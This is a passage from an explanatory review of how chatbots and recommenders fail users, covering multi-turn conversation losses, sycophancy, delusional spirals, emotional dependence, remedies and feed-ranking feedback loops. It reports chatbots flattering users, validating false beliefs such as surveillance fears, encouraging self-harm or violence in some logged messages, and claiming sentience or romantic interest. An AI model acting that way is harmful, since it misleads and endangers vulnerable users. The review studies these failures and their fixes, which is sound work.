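The team ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability as the 90th-percentile score, roughly what a model achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, splitting the instruction lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. With those changes, a model that had scored 90 on good runs and 65 on bad ones, a gap of 25, would score about 76 and 23, a gap of 53. Scores fall much more on bad runs, so a user can't infer much from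 one successful conversation about how the next will go.

Laban and colleagues traced the problem to several behaviors. The models tended to answer before they had enough information, filling the gaps with guesses. They kept building on those answers even after later messages contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies added assumptions that they later treated as the user's requirements.

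The simulated conversations were simpler than real ones because the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact and never gave up. Laban and colleagues therefore believe the losses are probably larger in practice. However, a real user might notice a wrong guess and correct it, which would reduce the losses.

Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the test with five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 0.193 points for GPT-4o, 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5.

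*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the test harder by having the user also change earlier details and switch tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems. On software tasks, its score fell from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by two points. Three other models fell to zero on the software tasks. At least some of those failures happened because the models used up their permitted number of actions, mostly on searching through files, so they don't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood the user.

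### Unreliable models or misread intentions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for these losses in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. Developers train models to be helpful, so when a request is incomplete, a model guesses what a typical user would mean and answers that. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may treat this as approval.

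Liu and colleagues express the idea by summing over everything the user might intend:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The first term on the right is the model's ability to carry out a known task, and the second is its ability to infer the task from the conversation. The paper attributes the lost performance to the second term. It proposes a separate model, a "mediator", that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model receives it. The mediator follows guidelines drawn from earlier conversations that failed and from versions of the same requests that succeeded. The paper reports that this recovered much of the lost performance.

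They also argue that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. This is true of the worker who never mentioned her foot, but not of the split-instruction experiments. In those, the model has all the information by the last message, and it does almost as well as usual when it gets the same pieces in a single list.

Li and colleagues tested another possible cause, the model's own earlier replies. They replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose by only 0.027. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably have happened on any second attempt. Removing the replies helped when the model had to issue commands to other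 software, but it usually made results worse when the task was writing code, perhaps because earlier drafts were useful.

### Training models to wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to use an ability they already had. The models first learned from example conversations to wait or ask for missing information until they had enough. The researchers then compared each model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer when given the same information in one message, and adjusted the model to bring the two closer together.

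They tried this on five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance on maths problems split across several messages. Llama 3.1 8B went from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it had scored when it got everything at once. Learning to wait raised its score only to 55.6%, so it also had to learn to use what it had been told. Telling untrained models to wait helped little and sometimes made them worse.

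This is evidence that training can close the gap, at least when the user eventually says everything that matters, as the simulated users always did. However, the smallest model lost 7.6 points on problems given as a list in a single message. The experiments also don't show whether the method works as well on the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

### Asking before answering

When a person leaves out an important fact, the most direct solution is for the chatbot to ask about it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ChatGPT in July 2026. A user writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The reply lists home remedies, such as toast and rice, and warning signs. It asks about major medical conditions only at the end, and someone who feels ill may stop reading before reaching the question. The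 patient in this example has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, but hasn't mentioned either, so they may need emergency care without the chatbot knowing it.

The researchers then tested three models on four cases of this kind. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice in their first reply in 9 of 12 conversations, before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told them to start with the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed, none of the 12 first replies gave such advice. But the instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction. The exact numbers mean little because there were only four cases and each model ran each case once.

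A vaguer instruction seems to help less. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients' stories that unfolded in stages, and told them only to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models' replies kept to that step 33.5% of the time. More often, they recommended a level of care too soon. Some replies to such messages mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions, and a dizzy person may struggle to tell which to act on first.

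Asking questions has drawbacks too. Liu and colleagues point out that users usually expect an immediate answer. After the first stage of Chen and colleagues' training, models tended to hold back from answering even when they had enough information. A sensible rule is for the model to ask only when the user's answer could change its advice, and to give safety advice first if waiting could be dangerous.

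### Restating the request and structured intake

If the information is already in the conversation, gathering it in one place helps. Laban and colleagues tried repeating all the user's earlier details with each new message, which improved results by 15% to 20% but still left them below the single-message level. They advise users to ask the model to combine everything they have said into one request, then start a new chat with it. Users who read the combined request first may also spot a wrong assumption. However, this method can't supply a fact that the user never mentioned.

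Structured intake deals with that problem by asking everyone a fixed set of questions. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The LLM finds a suitable flowchart and interprets the patient's free-text replies, while the flowchart determines what to ask next. With a good flowchart for back pain, the chatbot would ask the warehouse worker about numbness whether or not she thought it was relevant.

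In simulated conversations, the system included the right flowchart in its top three choices 95.29% of the time, and it interpreted replies and followed the charts with 99.10% accuracy. But real patients may misunderstand a question or stop halfway, and in Bean's trial simulated patients did much better than people. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing chatbots with a wide range of real users before release. Such a test is most useful if it records what people disclosed, what the model told them and what they decided, because a developer can then tell whether to improve the chatbot's questions or its answers.

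## Chat: agreement, false belief and dependence

A chatbot can have all the relevant facts and still give bad advice because it agrees too readily with the person asking. This sycophancy is often just flattery or inflated praise for a piece of work. But people also ask chatbots whether they treated a friend badly or whether their neighbours are spying on them, and agreeing with them can strengthen a bad decision or a false belief.

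### How training rewards agreement

After an LLM learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to make its replies useful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes the model produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. Some scores come from people, who click thumbs up or down or choose between two replies. The developer may also train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices and score replies automatically. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the LLM learns to agree with users.

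Other scores, such as those for accuracy and safety, can limit this, depending on how much each one counts. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to walk out of his sister's wedding. One reply tells him to apologize, and scores 0.9 for soundness and 0.5 for user approval. Another tells him he was protecting his boundaries, and scores 0.6 for soundness and 0.9 for approval. If soundness makes up 80% of the total, the first reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two scores count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

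Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

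The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Before the launch, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings.

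OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials went well. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and reported that the new model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

### How agreement builds within a conversation

Agreement can also grow during a single chat. Each reply an LLM writes continues the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so a model that has agreed several times has a pattern to continue. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models that had given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns.

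*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared single messages with multi-turn exchanges on medical questions. When users offered no evidence for their claims, models gave sycophantic answers in 1.99% of single-message trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. When users cited several fake sources, the rate rose to 3.08% in single-message trials but fell to 5.67% in multi-turn trials, so persistence was more effective without false evidence than with it.

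*SPINE* (2026) used an LLM to play a user who kept challenging a model's answer for up to 25 turns. Every model tested abandoned its position more often as the conversation went on. A short test can therefore underestimate how often a model gives in during longer conversations.

### What agreement does to people

Testing whether a model approves too readily of what people do is harder than testing whether it will accept that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements about people's actions. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are now old. On average, the 11 models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

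The researchers took 2,000 of the prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Reddit users' moral judgments may not be typical, but the forum result held when the researchers used other people's judgments instead.

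Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four forum dilemmas and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who did not.

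| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale for being right and half a point for repairing the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither the tone of the replies nor their label made a significant difference to either judgment, although participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them.

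The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused these differences. But there was no neutral group, so we can't tell how much sycophancy made people more certain and how much criticism made them less certain. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right. The experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether they later reconciled with anyone.

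### Why developers have a bad incentive

Participants preferred the version that made them less willing to apologize. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. A company that chooses between two models by comparing ratings or return visits will therefore tend to choose the more sycophantic one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company may then use that model's ratings to train the next one.

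Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this, because a developer that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing users. They suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Companies already face some pressure to reduce it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) mentions lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking, and a demand from 42 US states that AI companies guard against sycophancy.

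### What 1.5 million conversations show

These experiments don't show how often ordinary chats go wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Most of the researchers were affiliated with Anthropic or the University of Toronto. They looked for chats that could leave someone "disempowered", which they defined as holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

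A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats. A larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarized them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions were rarer.

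The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, sometimes ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that went against their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

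Sharma and colleagues sorted summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, to find out how the distortion happened. Most often, Claude validated something the user already believed. The next most common problem was false precision about things nobody could know, and outright invention was rare. In one group of severe cases, users treated coincidences or technical glitches as evidence of surveillance and asked whether they were crazy. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built further theories on its answers. A check that catches only invented facts would miss much of this distortion.

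These figures are rough estimates for one company's product. The study counted conversations rather than people and could not link one user's chats. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

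In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have become worse, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

The ratings support Cheng and colleagues' concern about incentives. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with a potential for distortion. Their ratings were below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings can steer a model away from harms that users notice, but users who have come to believe something false have no reason to rate the conversation badly.

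Training on human preferences doesn't always make the problem worse, though. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best replies. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

### Delusional spirals

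In the worst cases, a user and a chatbot build on each other's statements until the user loses touch with reality. Researchers call this a delusional spiral, and journalists often call it AI psychosis, which is not an established diagnosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages shared by 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. The chatbots often rephrased and extended what users had said, and told them that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications.

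When users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. These percentages come from only 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence. The participants joined the study because they had come to harm, so the figures show how bad such conversations can get but not how common they are.

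*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) used a simulation to test whether a sycophantic chatbot could lead a perfectly rational person into a false belief. The simulated user started out undecided about a claim and updated its belief correctly over 100 rounds of conversation. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more often the user spiralled into a false belief. A chatbot that made things up regardless of the user's opinion did less damage, because its errors did not reinforce what the user already thought.

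A simplified example shows how agreement misleads. After each reply, a rational person updates the odds that a belief is true:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if the belief is true) / P(reply if the belief is false)

Suppose a woman starts with even odds that she is right, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Ten agreeing replies would raise her odds to 1,024 to 1. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence, and she should still be undecided.

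The chatbot can cause this without saying anything false, by mentioning only the facts that support her. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots reinforce emotional attachment, cites the simulation as evidence that neither preventing invented facts nor warning users about sycophancy is enough. However, a simulation can't measure how often this happens to real people.

### How common severe cases are, and what causes them

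The best estimates of how many users show signs of serious illness come from companies. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages would represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

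These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because many people have such symptoms whether or not they use a chatbot. They are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, small changes in how it is measured can greatly change the result. OpenAI also designed its detection system to accept some false alarms.

Clinical evidence is still thin. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that most of it consists of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. In Danish psychiatric records, chatbot use appears to have harmed 38 patients, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In another review of medical records, 28 of 73 patients appeared to have AI psychosis. It was a first psychotic episode for 17 of those 28, and reviewers judged that the chatbot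 had amplified the symptoms in 18. Another 28 of the 73 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

One case shows why it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a psychotic episode. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. But drugs had triggered the episode, so he might have become ill without the chatbot.

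*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) lists existing psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and poor sleep among the circumstances of known cases, though some people had no psychiatric history. Mania can keep someone up all night typing to a chatbot, so heavy use may be a symptom as well as a possible cause. A researcher quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 review, concludes that the evidence can't establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

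The evidence that chatbots can reinforce ordinary mistaken beliefs is stronger, because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the replies in their experiments. The same process could plausibly worsen delusions in people who are already vulnerable. To test this, researchers need dated chat logs alongside medical histories to see whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

### Emotional dependence

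Emotional attachment often accompanies sycophancy, but the two are different. *CoMPASS* explains that a chatbot can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, and can try to form an emotional bond without agreeing with anything.

Of the 19 people in the chat-log study, 15 expressed romantic interest in a chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romantic replies kept people talking, since someone who is already attached is likely to send romantic messages and to stay longer.

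OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated the chatbot as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. A few users said they could not make even basic decisions without it.

Dependence can be hard to distinguish from useful support. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose human support had collapsed, and most of the others involved people who had some support, but with gaps. The chatbot may have replaced friends and family in some cases and been the only help available in others. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the reliance or the lack of human support came first.

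### What the fixes achieve

Retraining seems to help a great deal. After its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI measured whether replies followed its own guidelines, not whether users got better.

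In *DelusionEval*, an independent test of newer models, Moore and colleagues gave different models 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced harm. Another LLM then judged each model's next reply. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of behaviour.

| Model | Promoted delusions | Sycophantic | Romantic or otherwise personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
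| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% |

GPT-4o did much better the second time, largely because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original replies were especially bad. The last two rows are therefore the fairest comparison, and they still show a large improvement. But other companies' models varied widely. One version of Grok 4.20 promoted delusions in about 70% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 gave romantic or personal replies 27.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

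Longer conversations remain a problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, however, the safest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious over conversations of more than 100 turns with a fictional user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. This suggests that a model can use a long history to recognize a problem. But that test followed one invented user, while *DelusionEval* used many real exchanges, so long chats can't yet be considered safe.

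*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that long conversations increased delusion-related language, but that giving the chatbot an updated score for such language at each turn reduced or reversed the increase. The result is promising, though a change in someone's language doesn't necessarily mean a change in their beliefs.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short safety notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In the company's tests of long single conversations, the update as a whole improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The update does not cover delusions, although *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people who turn to chatbots in distress also hold delusional beliefs.

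When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction may not last. A statistical analysis of the 19 users' chat logs found that their messages influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's own earlier replies had a lasting influence. A user who asks for more criticism may get it for a few turns before the old pattern returns. Starting a new chat removes those earlier replies, unless the product's memory carries them over.

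To address emotional dependence, a developer can also limit the role the chatbot plays. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18 or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. The model scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of how it handles teenagers' emotional reliance. For adults, OpenAI says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships, a rule that leaves more room for judgment about when support has become dependence.

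## Recommendations: biased ranking and feedback loops

A recommender learns from how people respond to its suggestions, but people can only respond to what it has shown them. Clicks reward items that were already near the top, so the recommender's outputs shape the data it learns from next. This is called a feedback loop, and chatbots can develop one too when users' ratings reward agreement.

### How a recommender learns from clicks

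Most recommenders repeat the same steps. The system selects perhaps a few hundred items out of millions, and a model predicts how the user would respond to each one. The system ranks the items by these predictions and records what the user clicks, watches or buys. The developer then trains the model on these records. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, including whether the user would reply or spend at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

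A simple model of clicks separates an item's appeal from its position:

P(click) = P(the user sees the item) × P(the item appeals to a user who sees it)

Suppose the insurer's app from the back-pain example lists two exercise programmes, and each appeals to 20% of the people who see it. Everyone sees the first, but only half of users scroll down to the second. If the app shows the list 1,000 times, the first gets 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 clicks, and the second gets 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100. A model trained on the raw clicks will score the first programme twice as high, so the app will keep it on top. The second would have to be more than twice as appealing to overtake it.

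Position bias is the tendency of people or models to choose an item because of its place in a list. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky. Users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared first in their feed as one that never rose above fifth place. The positions were not random, so some of that gap may exist because the better papers were at the top.

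### Correcting for position

If the developer knows how often people see each position, they can correct the bias by dividing an item's clicks by its chance of being seen. The first programme then scores 200/1.0 = 200 and the second 100/0.5 = 200, so the model rates them equally.

To estimate those chances, the developer can swap the positions of the two programmes for a random group of users. If the same programme gets 200 clicks per 1,000 showings at the top and 100 in second place, the difference comes from its position.

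The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many users see each position. If half of users see the second position but a developer thinks only a quarter do, the developer will divide the second programme's 100 clicks by 0.25 and rate it twice as highly as the first. The results also become erratic far down the list. An equally appealing item that only 1% of users see gets an average of two clicks per 1,000 showings, and each click counts as 100. About one time in seven, it gets no clicks and is rated zero. The correction can't help with items the app never shows, because they have no click data.

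People may also click the top item because they trust the app to put the best one first. If they open a weak programme at the top almost as often as a good one, dividing clicks by the chance of being seen can't fully correct the bias, because an item's appeal also depends on its position.

Randomized exploration, showing some items at random to learn about them, helps with items that the app rarely or never shows. Suppose the app puts an untested programme in second place for 1,000 of its 100,000 users. If the programme appeals to 10% of those who see it instead of the usual 20%, the app loses about 50 clicks. If it appeals to 30%, the app gains about 50 clicks and has found a better option for the other 99,000 users. But an unsuitable exercise programme could also hurt someone's back. Exploration can't find an option that the app doesn't have, such as the doctor's appointment that the warehouse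 worker needed.

### How popular items stay popular

Popularity bias means that already popular items get more exposure than their appeal justifies. Suppose two exercise programmes are new, and on the first morning one gets three clicks and the other gets one, by chance. The app moves the first to the top, where it gets twice as many clicks as the other. After a month, thousands of clicks make the first programme look more appealing, even though its lead began by chance.

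Social media feeds favour popular posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, would see in its algorithmic feed with the first 100 in its chronological feed. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. This gap isn't an exact measure of popularity bias, because popular posts may be better and the chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had less time to collect likes.

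*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the runs. Engagement also spread more evenly across the accounts that people already followed.

The effects of a feedback loop can last after a user turns the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. At the end, 11.7% of the chronological-feed users who were moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. Among participants who recorded their feeds, switching to the algorithm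 raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by nine percentage points.

Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

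Human reviewers may not notice such a loop. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that small errors in a recommender can build on one another while each looks trivial to the person checking. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper and offers no new data.

### What people click and what they want

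Even with a perfect correction for position, the developer would learn only what people click. Someone may reply to a post because it made her angry, and the model will count her reply as a success.

Milli and colleagues tested how much clicks and preferences differ on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, where 0.2 again counts as small.

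| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets. But they liked its political choices less, even though Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's choices, but also more happiness.

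Without the comparison with recent tweets, a finding that angry tweets get more replies could be explained by users choosing to follow angry people. But the study captured each feed at one moment and measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show lasting changes in attitudes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by what people say they want

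One remedy is to ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each user's roughly 20 tweets according to whether the user had said they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The resulting top ten contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's choices.

But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that readers wanted equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A platform would have far more than 20 posts to choose from, so the trade-off might be smaller in practice.

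Surveys also produce much less data than clicks because few people answer them. Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers and combine those predictions with predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention. This suggests that using surveys need not hurt a platform's business, but the evidence is industry experts' opinion, not a public experiment.

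User controls, such as a "show less" button, also let people state a preference. Milli and colleagues cite research in which people often struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with such controls. Many people may never use them. Before the X experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers have also tested new rankings on real users, with browser extensions that reorder posts before they appear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the US in summer 2024. An LLM scored political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least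 four of them.

After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. The main outcome was how warmly people felt about the other party, rated from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Change in exposure to flagged posts | Change in warmth towards the other party |
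|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The changes are still small, and their confidence intervals extend almost to zero. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey after the experiment. Engagement did not change significantly, although a larger study might have detected a small change.

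*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings. Another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

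Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only the first two rankings had significant effects individually, of 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, so a rule that adds variety won't necessarily reduce hostility. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

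The new rankings barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. However, they reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially when the ranking added news. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage caused no significant drop in how people rated their experience, so it is the more promising of the two.

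These estimates may be too low, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people might also start writing different posts, which an experiment on individual users can't measure.

Another field experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested a Bluesky feed ranking designed to diversify how extreme the posts were. The ranking reportedly gave users a more accurate idea of other people's norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

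### Are people trapped in filter bubbles?

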